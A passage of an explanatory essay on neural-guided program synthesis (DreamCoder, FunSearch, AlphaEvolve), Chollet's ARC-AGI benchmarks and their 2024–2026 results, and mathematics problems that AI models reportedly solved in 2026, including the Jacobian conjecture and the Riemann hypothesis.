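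The guide will sometimes drop an operation that the solution needs. If it keeps the right one 95% of the time at each step, it keeps all 12 with probability 0.95^12, or about 54%. Keeping three operations per step might raise the 95% to 99%. The search would then cover 531,441 programs, which would still take only half a second, and would contain the solution about 89% of the time. Many systems try programs in order of the probability the guide assigns them, instead of using a fixed cut-off. A bad guide wastes time but can't make a wrong program pass the check, so the guide can be much less reliable than the verifier.

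Microsoft Research's *Neural-Guided Deductive Search* (2018) is an early example of this division of labour. Deductive search works backwards from the desired output. For example, the last step in producing "A.L." might be to join "A." to "L.", which leaves two smaller problems. However, the number of ways to split a problem grows quickly. The alternative at the time was a neural network that wrote the whole program. According to Microsoft Research, these networks needed a lot of training data, usually generated at random, and tended to write unnatural programs that failed on new inputs. The combined system kept the deductive search and used a network to predict which branches were worth exploring, making the search up to 12 times faster.

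### Why programs make good answers

A program does the same thing every time it runs. One that adds two numbers correctly by carrying digits will work on numbers far longer than any in its examples, whereas a neural network trained on short sums may get long ones wrong. This consistency also makes programs easy to test. A researcher can hold back some examples during the search and then run the finished program on them, as with Alan Turing's initials.

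Programs also work well as parts of other programs. Once a synthesiser has a working function that extracts the initials from a name, it can use that function as a single step in a program that builds email addresses, and a person reading the program can see what each part does.

The argument that short programs generalise better rests on how few of them there are. With 10 operations to choose from, there are 1,000 three-step programs and 10^12 twelve-step programs. If each wrong program has a one-in-a-million chance of matching all the examples by luck, then on average 0.001 wrong three-step programs will match, compared with a million wrong twelve-step programs. A three-step program that fits is therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, while a twelve-step program that fits probably is one, unless there are many more examples.

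The principle of minimum description length turns this into a score: the length of the program plus the length of a list correcting its errors. The lowest score is best. "Always write A.L." scores best when the column has only one name, but with a thousand names it needs a very long list of corrections, while the rule about first letters stays the same length. The score depends on the programming language, since a rule that takes one step in a language with a function for initials may take six in a language without one. A system that can add functions to its own language can therefore change which solutions are short, and so which ones it can find.

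### DreamCoder builds its own library

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this. It belongs to the field that Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, in *Neurosymbolic Programming*, survey, in which researchers combine neural networks with symbolic programs. DreamCoder starts with a few basic operations and a collection of tasks, each defined by examples, and repeats three stages:

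1. **Solving:** A neural network looks at each task and estimates which functions its solution will use. The search tries the likeliest programs first and keeps those that reproduce the examples.
2. **Building the library:** The system looks for fragments that the successful programs have in common, rewriting the programs where that exposes a shared fragment. It makes a fragment into a new function if this shortens the library and the programs taken together.
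3. **Dreaming:** The system writes random programs with its current library and runs them to see what they do. Each one becomes a practice task with a known solution, and the network trains on these as well as on the real tasks it has solved.

The dreaming stage depends on being able to run programs. Running any random program on any inputs automatically produces a correct set of examples, so the supply of training data for the network is unlimited.

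The library helps by shortening the program the system has to find. Suppose that, in the 12-step example, the system has learned ten new functions that each do the work of three steps. It now has 20 functions to choose from at each step, but the solution may need only four steps, so there are 20^4, or 160,000, programs to search. That is about six million times fewer than before, without any help from the guide.

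For example, DreamCoder learned a function for finding the largest number in a list, used it to build one for finding the nth largest, and used that to write a short program that sorts lists. It found the program in under ten minutes. Ellis and colleagues estimated that a blind search for the same program, written out in the original operations, would take more than 10^72 years. In another experiment, they gave the system basic operations from the 1959 version of the Lisp programming language. After about a year of processor time (five days on 64 processors), it had rebuilt many of the standard tools of modern functional programming.

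Programmers already knew all of these tools. People also chose the starting operations and a set of tasks that built up from easy to hard. The network had to learn each field from scratch.

### FunSearch puts a language model in the loop

A language model trained on a great deal of human code can guide the search without learning each field from scratch. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in *Nature* in December 2023, used one in this way. Its best-known result concerns the cap set problem, which the card game Set illustrates. Each card in the game has four features with three options each, and three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. A player can lay out at most 20 of the 81 cards without including a set. With eight features there would be 6,561 cards, and nobody knows the maximum. Before FunSearch, the largest known collection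 had 496 cards.

There are about 10^1975 ways to choose a collection from 6,561 cards, far too many to try, but it is easy to check whether a given collection contains a set. Any two cards determine the one card that would complete a set with them. For a collection of 512 cards, the checker goes through all 130,816 pairs and checks that the completing card is never in the collection.

FunSearch looks for a program that builds a good collection, instead of looking for the collection itself. The researchers wrote most of this program by hand. It goes through the cards in order of priority and adds each one that doesn't complete a set. They left only the function that assigns the priorities for the language model to write. FunSearch then works in a loop:

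1. It picks two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the weaker one first.
2. The language model writes what it predicts the next version would be.
3. An evaluator runs the program, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise scores it by the size of the collection it builds.
4. The new version goes into the database, which consists of separate populations so that one early success can't take over. From time to time FunSearch wipes out the weaker half of the populations and restarts each from a good program in one of the others.

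The search found a collection of 512 cards, but in only 4 of 140 runs. Each run involved a very large number of proposals, most of them useless.

Because the answer was a program, the researchers could read it. In the code for a related problem, they noticed that certain groups of features were interchangeable. They restricted later searches to solutions with that symmetry. With this restriction, FunSearch raised the known lower limit on the largest collection's growth rate per feature from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest improvement in about 20 years.

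FunSearch also found rules for packing items into bins as they arrive, without knowing what comes next. On one family of test lists with 100,000 items, the standard method of putting each item in the fullest bin with room for it used nearly 4% more bins than the theoretical minimum. FunSearch's rule used about 0.03% more, even though the search had scored its candidates on lists of only 5,000 items, one-twentieth as long.

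### AlphaEvolve extends the method

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same loop on larger programs. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. Two versions of Google's Gemini model then propose edits. The faster one supplies many ideas and the stronger one supplies fewer but better ones. The evaluator can run cheap tests first, so that it spends hours only on programs that pass them. The main differences from FunSearch are these:

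| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | One function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | Any |
| Time to test one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Proposals needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger language model | None found | Better results |

AlphaEvolve's most publicised result was in matrix multiplication, an operation on grids of numbers that accounts for much of the computation in training neural networks. Multiplying two four-by-four grids by the textbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that, applied twice, needs 49. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48 for grids of complex numbers, by improving a program that searches for such methods. Anyone can check the result exactly by expanding the formulas and comparing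 them with the textbook ones.

DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%, including the hexagon packing. It also showed that at least 593 spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Most of the problems involved constructing an object with a better score, which suits the method well. Many mathematical questions do not take that form, and AlphaEvolve could only work on problems for which someone could write an evaluator.

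Google found practical uses for it too. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Another program made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. Google preferred the scheduling rule to a neural network partly because engineers could read it, predict what it would do and fix it if it went wrong.

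DeepMind also tested which parts of the system mattered. Results were worse when the model had to start from the original program every time instead of building on earlier successes, and when only a smaller language model made the proposals. The search and the language model therefore both contributed, which is relevant to a long-running dispute about whether such systems should use language models.

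### Chollet's case for program synthesis

François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, has made the best-known argument that they should not be at the centre. He starts by distinguishing skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it learns to do something new. Enough practice can produce skill at almost anything, so a high exam score after training on millions of similar questions is weak evidence of intelligence.

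In the June 2024 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet applied this distinction to language models. He argued that a model learns a vast number of small procedures from its training text and retrieves whichever fits the request. This works well for familiar problems, but a truly unfamiliar one requires assembling a new procedure on the spot, which he said language models were very bad at.

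In *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, Knoop and Chollet (2024) argue for combining the two approaches because neither is enough alone. Neural networks are good at quick, approximate judgments but need a lot of data and are unreliable at exact reasoning. Program search can learn an exact rule from two or three examples but has too many programs to try. A network can judge where the search should look, as in the 12-step example.

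Chollet left Google after ten years and founded a laboratory called Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, to pursue this, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. In the design The Decoder describes, the system keeps a library of building blocks. Given a new problem, it uses learned intuition to keep the number of combinations manageable, and a symbolic component assembles the blocks into a program. The system adds any useful new abstractions it discovers to the library. This closely resembles DreamCoder, but Ndea aims to build one system that does this for any problem.

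Ndea has since described a more radical aim, which is to replace gradient descent with what it calls "symbolic descent". Deep learning relies on gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers slightly in whatever direction reduces its errors. This doesn't work for programs, because changing one operation can alter the output completely, and there is often no slightly better version nearby. Summify's *François Chollet*, a summary of his March 2026 interview on Y Combinator's podcast, describes the goal of symbolic descent as finding the shortest symbolic model that explains the data. Chollet expects such models to need less data and generalise better, for the reasons behind minimum description length. He also suggests that the core of a general reasoning system, working on a large store of knowledge, might fit in under 10,000 lines of code. He gives the approach around a 10 to 15% chance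 of success.

In the same interview, Chollet explained why language models had nevertheless become so good at programming. Unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) and other reward signals let models practise extensively on code through RLVR, which teaches them to predict what code will do when it runs. He thinks this makes them more skilled but not necessarily better at unfamiliar problems. Essay writing has no comparable way to score an attempt, he said, and reasoning models have improved slowly at it.

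### What happened on ARC-AGI

Chollet built a test for his argument, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), which he published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which some rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow. This is the same kind of problem as Ada Lovelace's initials, but with pictures instead of text. A solver that writes a program can check it by running it on the given pairs before answering, which a solver that draws the answer directly can't do.

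In 2024 ordinary language models did badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5%, and Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year. Less than a week after the interview came out, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported 50% on the public test puzzles using GPT-4o. He had the model write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, then checked them and kept those that reproduced the given pairs.

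In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing, so a model passed Chollet's threshold in about six months. Chollet argued at the time that o3 was a different kind of system, which seemed to search through possible chains of reasoning much as a synthesiser searches through programs. He had a point, since making GPT-4o's predecessors larger had barely helped. But o3 was still a language model trained further by reinforcement learning, and his 2024 forecast was wrong about how far that could go. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces, Chollet also wrote that ARC-AGI-1 was deliberately simple, and that passing it shows only "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems.

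Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation released harder puzzles as ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, and small video games as ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. At each step they see a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. In March the best language model scored 0.51%. By July the best score was 7.78%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%.

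Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. The "provider adapter" preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter. In what follows, standard-harness scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and all others come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

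| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, best harness | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

Doing well on the puzzles evidently does not guarantee that a model can explore an unfamiliar game. Inkling 2 Small, released by Thinking Machines in November 2026, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two sets of puzzles but only 2.55% on the games.

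It is still unclear how much program synthesis contributed to the high scores. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a system that uses it openly. A language model writes its current theory of a game as a runnable program, compares the program's predictions with everything that has happened so far, and revises the program when they don't match. It then plans its moves inside the program, where mistakes don't affect the real game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it.

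Some of that gain may not have come from writing programs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found that letting the same model keep its earlier reasoning, and condense it when it grew too long, tripled its score. Schema also replayed any game on which it scored below 80 and kept the better result. But GPT-6 Astra did something similar to writing programs without a harness that told it to. ARC Prize reports that it represented the games as logical rules and invented a compact notation to track the state of play and plan ahead. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

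Program search has had mixed results on the ARC puzzles. According to ARC Prize, SOAR, a system that trains a language model on records of its own searches, reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1. *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, from Trelis, reports that two researchers then spent three months extending SOAR to ARC-AGI-2 and scored 1.67%. The winner of the 2025 competition, a neural system that predicted the answer grids directly, scored 24%.

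At the other extreme, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, used no neural network. Its program searches for short programs that compress each puzzle, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combining it with the 2025 winner raised the score to 31.53%, so it solved some puzzles that the neural system missed. The best competition entry scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026.

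### Is the language model the wrong tool?

Chollet claims that machines will make discoveries soonest where a program can check the answers, and that language models are the wrong tool for proposing those answers. These claims are separate, though people often treat them as one. The first could be right even if the second is wrong, because a checker that counts cards or multiplications gives the same result whoever or whatever wrote the program being checked.

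FunSearch and AlphaEvolve support the claim about checkable fields and count against the strong version of the claim about language models. In both systems a language model proposed every change, and some of the resulting programs beat the best that people had found. Language models now do much of the proposing in other searches too, including those behind the mathematical proofs of 2026. ARC Prize itself described leading systems as "neither purely deep learning nor purely symbolic" when it announced its October 2026 research summit. Knoop and Chollet had recommended something close to this combination, but the neural half is a language model and does much more of the work than they expected.

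A weaker version of the claim is that language models work but are wasteful. The ARC-AGI-3 run on which GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% cost nearly $19,000, and the model had first learned from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The model already needs fewer actions than most people to master a new game, but people are still far more efficient if all its earlier training counts too, as it does in Chollet's original definition of intelligence. This inefficiency matters little to someone who only wants a better sorting program, but it would matter a great deal in a field with few examples to learn from.

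A language model may also be poor at finding ideas unlike anything in its training text. It tends to produce code that resembles human code, which makes it much better than random search but could also make it very unlikely to propose an alien solution. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize Foundation plans to test something like this with ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, whose tasks are meant to require new ideas and not just new combinations of known ones.

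## What has AI found in mathematics and computing that no person had found?

When language models first seemed to solve open problems in mathematics, many of the answers turned out to be in print already. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, recalls in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that this made the claims easy to laugh off. He wrote the piece in May, after ChatGPT had produced what he considered PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from him. Over the next seven months, language models settled several questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades.

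### Two conjectures that turned out to be false

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one centimetre apart when you mark a given number of points on a sheet of paper. In a big square grid with a spacing of one centimetre, each point has four others at that distance, which makes about two pairs per point. In a grid five times finer, a centimetre is either five steps along a row or column, or the diagonal of a rectangle measuring three steps by four. Each point then has 12 others at that distance, which makes about six pairs per point.

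Paul Erdős posed the problem in 1946. He showed that in suitable grids the number of pairs per point grows without limit as the number of points increases, but very slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements that do. For arbitrarily large values of n, they have n points and at least n^(1+c) pairs, where c is a fixed positive number. A single arrangement could not refute a conjecture about growth, so the model gave a method for constructing arrangements and a proof that the method works. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes Gowers as saying that the model used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no person should get credit for the solution.

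The Jacobian conjecture is about when a function can be undone. For example, the function that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y) can be undone by squaring the second number and subtracting the result from the first. A function's Jacobian determinant measures how much the function stretches or shrinks a small area around each point, and for this function it is 1 everywhere. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed that if a function consists of polynomials and its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then other polynomials will always undo it. The conjecture was one of 18 problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale set for the 21st century, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*.

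On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted on X a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's Claude Fable 5 model. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from his post. The counterexample is a function that fits in a few lines. A computer can multiply out its Jacobian determinant to check that the variables cancel, then confirm that two different inputs give the same output, which means the function has no inverse. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that other people had verified the result by the next morning.

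According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), the hard part was finding the right function among many possibilities, and the model seems to have combined learned intuition with extensive computer search. This is the famous result most like the hexagon puzzle.

### OpenAI's ten problems

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) singles out two of them.

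One example is the multicolour Ramsey problem. The goal is to find the largest group in which every two people can be joined by a coloured line without any three forming a triangle of a single colour. With two colours, the answer is five people, who can be arranged in a circle with neighbours joined in red and all other pairs in blue. Two more colours allow a group five times as large, because you can take five copies of the old group and use the new colours to join the copies in the same pattern. Ten colours therefore allow at least 5^5, or 3,125, people, a growth factor of about 2.24 per colour.

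Mathematicians had found constructions with a factor above 3, but nobody knew whether the factor had a limit. OpenAI's model proved that it has none, so the factor for the largest possible group eventually exceeds any fixed number. Gowers had once worked on the problem and had not necessarily expected to see a solution in his lifetime.

The other problem comes from group theory. A group is a collection of reversible operations that combine according to fixed rules, like the turns of a Rubik's cube, and it may be infinite. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite deck of cards can imitate any finite part of it as closely as you like. Doing two shuffles in a row must put almost every card in the same place as the shuffle for the combined operation, and the shuffles for two different operations must put almost every card in different places. Nobody had found a non-sofic group until the model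 constructed one. Gowers had gathered from talks that the problem was among the most important open ones in the field.

These answers are much harder to check than the Jacobian counterexample. Nobody can try every deck of cards, so showing that a group is not sofic requires a proof that no deck will work. It is also unclear how much people contributed. The papers' only listed author is "OpenAI", according to Quanta Magazine. When the magazine asked about a later paper signed the same way, a spokesperson said that everyone at the company had contributed.

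### Ten thousand agents, then four thousand problems

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. A famous open question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced a flow that blows up when an outside force pushes on the fluid.

*Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026) summarises the company's account. About 10,000 agents, copies of a model working with little supervision, took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution. Writing and checking a proof in Lean took another 17 hours. If all the agents ran for all 88 hours, the search used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for a single agent. Groups of agents explored different versions of the problem and shared what they learned.

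There is a dispute over how much of this was new. The day before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a related result, found with Alpöge, for fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster questioned whether the company had benefited from the pair's private sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Guillen (2026) points out in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* that Buckmaster also gave considerable credit to earlier ideas of the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

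On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that an unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

Such a prompt need not contain much mathematics. *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) gives an example that names a problem, suggests earlier work to build on, and tells the model to keep trying, check its results and produce both a paper and a Lean proof. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, writes that models given prompts like this have solved some problems she had tried and failed to solve, though the prompts do not work on every problem.

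### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are below a given number. It predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that for primes up to a large number x, the error is at most about √x × ln(x) / 25, which comes to about 550 for a million.

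The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Under the hypothesis, every zero of this function (every input for which the output is zero), apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2. A single exception would have disproved it. Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many zeros, so only a proof could rule one out.

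On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which develop Lean's mathematical library, certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The verification also covers the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

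*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) traces the idea to Stepanov's method, which proves a simpler version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. The method bounds the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there are at most ten solutions.

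This is difficult because ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating a repeated zero with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind.

Alpöge's notes on the work run from 6 October to 16 November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. He says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

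He published no paper because a written version had passed 250,000 pages. He released only the Lean code, which has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files and no comments. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it all.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to it and to a 265-page guide for human readers. The guide relies on thirteen statements it does not fully prove. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, but nobody can yet explain the whole proof.

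### One prompt or an expert guide

In August, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had already asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, the model tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

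This produced a better lower bound on the share of zeros with real part 1/2. Scientific American quotes the number theorist James Maynard as saying there was "no pathway" from these approaches to the hypothesis itself. Even a share of 100% would leave room for rare exceptions, just as 100% of whole numbers, in the limit, are not perfect squares.

Three months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis by a different route. The comparison suggests that his guidance mattered, and according to Quanta Magazine, this proof needed an expert, unlike other recent AI results. But Alpöge spent about six weeks on it instead of a few days and may have used a better model, so his expertise may not be the only reason for the difference.

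Google DeepMind also used an expert guide for a result it posted on 2 December. In the whole numbers, 6 splits into primes only as 2 × 3. If you allow the square root of −5, 6 is also (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and neither factorisation breaks down further. Number systems like this one have a class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails. The Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts how often each possible class group occurs.

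A team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano proved one case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture using an internal version of Gemini 4, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026). A computer checked the main theorems.

Outside these projects, mathematicians also spend a good deal of time supervising models. *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026) describes one routine. Idrissi gives any promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find the mistake, and then reads the argument critically himself. He does not treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent.

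### Game code and cryptography

One of the clearest cases in programming is the reconstruction of source code for old video games. Developers write a game in source code that people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine code, which is all that players receive. Reconstructing the source code used to take volunteer teams years, but by October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to do it much faster. On 15 October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, as 404 Media reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*.

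TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that decompilation suits AI agents because a computer can check the result against the original. The strictest check compiles the new source code and compares the output with the original game, byte by byte. It can do this for one function at a time, so an agent gets credit for partial progress.

Here, the original program can be used to check the AI's source code without revealing the original source code. But the game's developers once had that source code, so the AI is recovering something people already knew. An exact match also does not show whether the new code is easy to read, because compiling usually discards the programmers' comments and many of the names they chose.

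A discovery in cryptography seems to be new. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*.

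### Which problems yield?

In his August post, Gowers noticed that almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved were settled by counterexamples. A counterexample is one object that disproves a claim about every case. This pattern might suggest that models are good at finding objects and bad at proving general statements.

Gowers doubts this explanation. When mathematicians prove theorems, they also look for objects, such as an intermediate statement that makes the rest of the proof work. Whether people call something a "counterexample" depends on what they expected. Few experts firmly believed that every group was sofic, so he would call OpenAI's group an example rather than a counterexample. He had weakly expected the Ramsey result.

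Gowers suggests that models do well where wide knowledge and many attempts are enough. Hugo Duminil-Copin, also a Fields medallist, writes in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026) that the models have encyclopedic knowledge of his field, while he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs. Gowers also notes that experts are often amazed by a solution at first, then decide that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint.

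Gowers thinks models still lack a "nose" for which approaches lead somewhere. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, its replies often included a claimed reduction of his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after it had happened five times without obvious progress. He thinks models may struggle to learn which approaches are promising because published proofs leave out the dead ends. Models can also make so many attempts that they have less need to choose carefully.

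A nose does the same job as the guide in program synthesis. Suppose an expert can narrow each step of a proof to two options and a model can only narrow it to five. The model can make up for this with speed if the search is short, but not if it is long:

| Steps in the search | Two options per step | Five options per step |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4,096 paths | 244 million paths |
| 24 | 17 million paths | 60 million billion paths |

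A computer checking a million paths a second would finish the model's 12-step search in about four minutes, but the model's 24-step search would take about 1,900 years. The expert's 24-step search has far fewer paths and would take the same computer 17 seconds. On this account, humans keep an advantage on problems whose solutions take many steps to reach, with many options at each step.

Gowers also said he would change his mind if AI produced a proof as surprising as one from 2016 about cap sets, the collections of cards that contain no "set". Building large collections, as FunSearch did, only gives a lower limit on how fast the largest one grows with each added feature. The 2016 proof ruled out growth by a factor of more than 2.756 per feature. Earlier proofs had not brought this upper limit below 3, and Gowers found the method completely different from anything he had thought of trying.

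The results since August give mixed support to his account:

| Result | Month in 2026 | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | May | Example |
| Jacobian conjecture | July | Example |
| Non-sofic group | August | Example |
| Multicolour Ramsey problem | August | Example |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | September | Example |
| No Landau–Siegel zeros | October | Theorem |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Theorem |
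| One case of Cohen–Lenstra | December | Theorem |

The September flow fits well, because a huge search produced an example in an area where people had already developed useful ideas. The theorems fit less well. Landau–Siegel zeros are hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions that would disturb the pattern of the primes, and OpenAI announced in October that it had proved there are none. Alpöge's proof confirms that conclusion, though not OpenAI's argument for it, by showing that all the relevant zeros have real part 1/2.

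Gowers's observation that the strongest theorems lagged behind the strongest counterexamples was therefore out of date within about three months. He had expected something like this, and wrote that his post might soon be interesting mainly as a record of early August. The table has only eight famous results, so the move from examples to theorems could also reflect which problems the companies chose to attempt. New examples also continued to appear. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the day of the Riemann announcement.

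It is less clear whether his explanation has failed too. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which is what wide knowledge would produce. The first version was more than 200 times longer than it needed to be, so the search was not efficient. Some of the intuition about where to look may also have come from Alpöge, since he made that choice.

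However, Claude came up with the decisive idea, which no specialist had found in more than 160 years. To pass Gowers's test, a method must seem natural in hindsight, and nobody can judge that until people understand the proof. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* predicts that when a candidate appears, people will argue about whether the method was already in the training data.

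### How often does an attempt succeed?

Of these announcements, only the October release gives enough information to calculate a success rate. The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9.3%. The rate for complete solutions is lower, because the 372 include partial progress and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error.

This is remarkable for open research problems, and few mathematicians solve that many in a career. But someone who picked a problem from OpenAI's list and sent a single prompt should still have expected to fail about nine times out of ten, which a reader can't tell from the 372 successes alone.

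The August announcement does not give enough information for a similar estimate. Ten solved problems would be a 50% success rate if the model had attempted 20, and 0.5% if it had attempted 2,000. Failures before a success are also easy to overlook. Claude's 650 failed ideas in August are consistent with any true success rate up to about 0.5% per idea.

The Riemann hypothesis is less open to this objection. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that before this proof one could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI had solved just happened to be easy for it. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance more often than any other problem as a sign of dangerously capable AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035. The result is therefore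 strong evidence of what a model and an expert can do together, but it gives little indication of how often they would succeed on another problem of the same difficulty.

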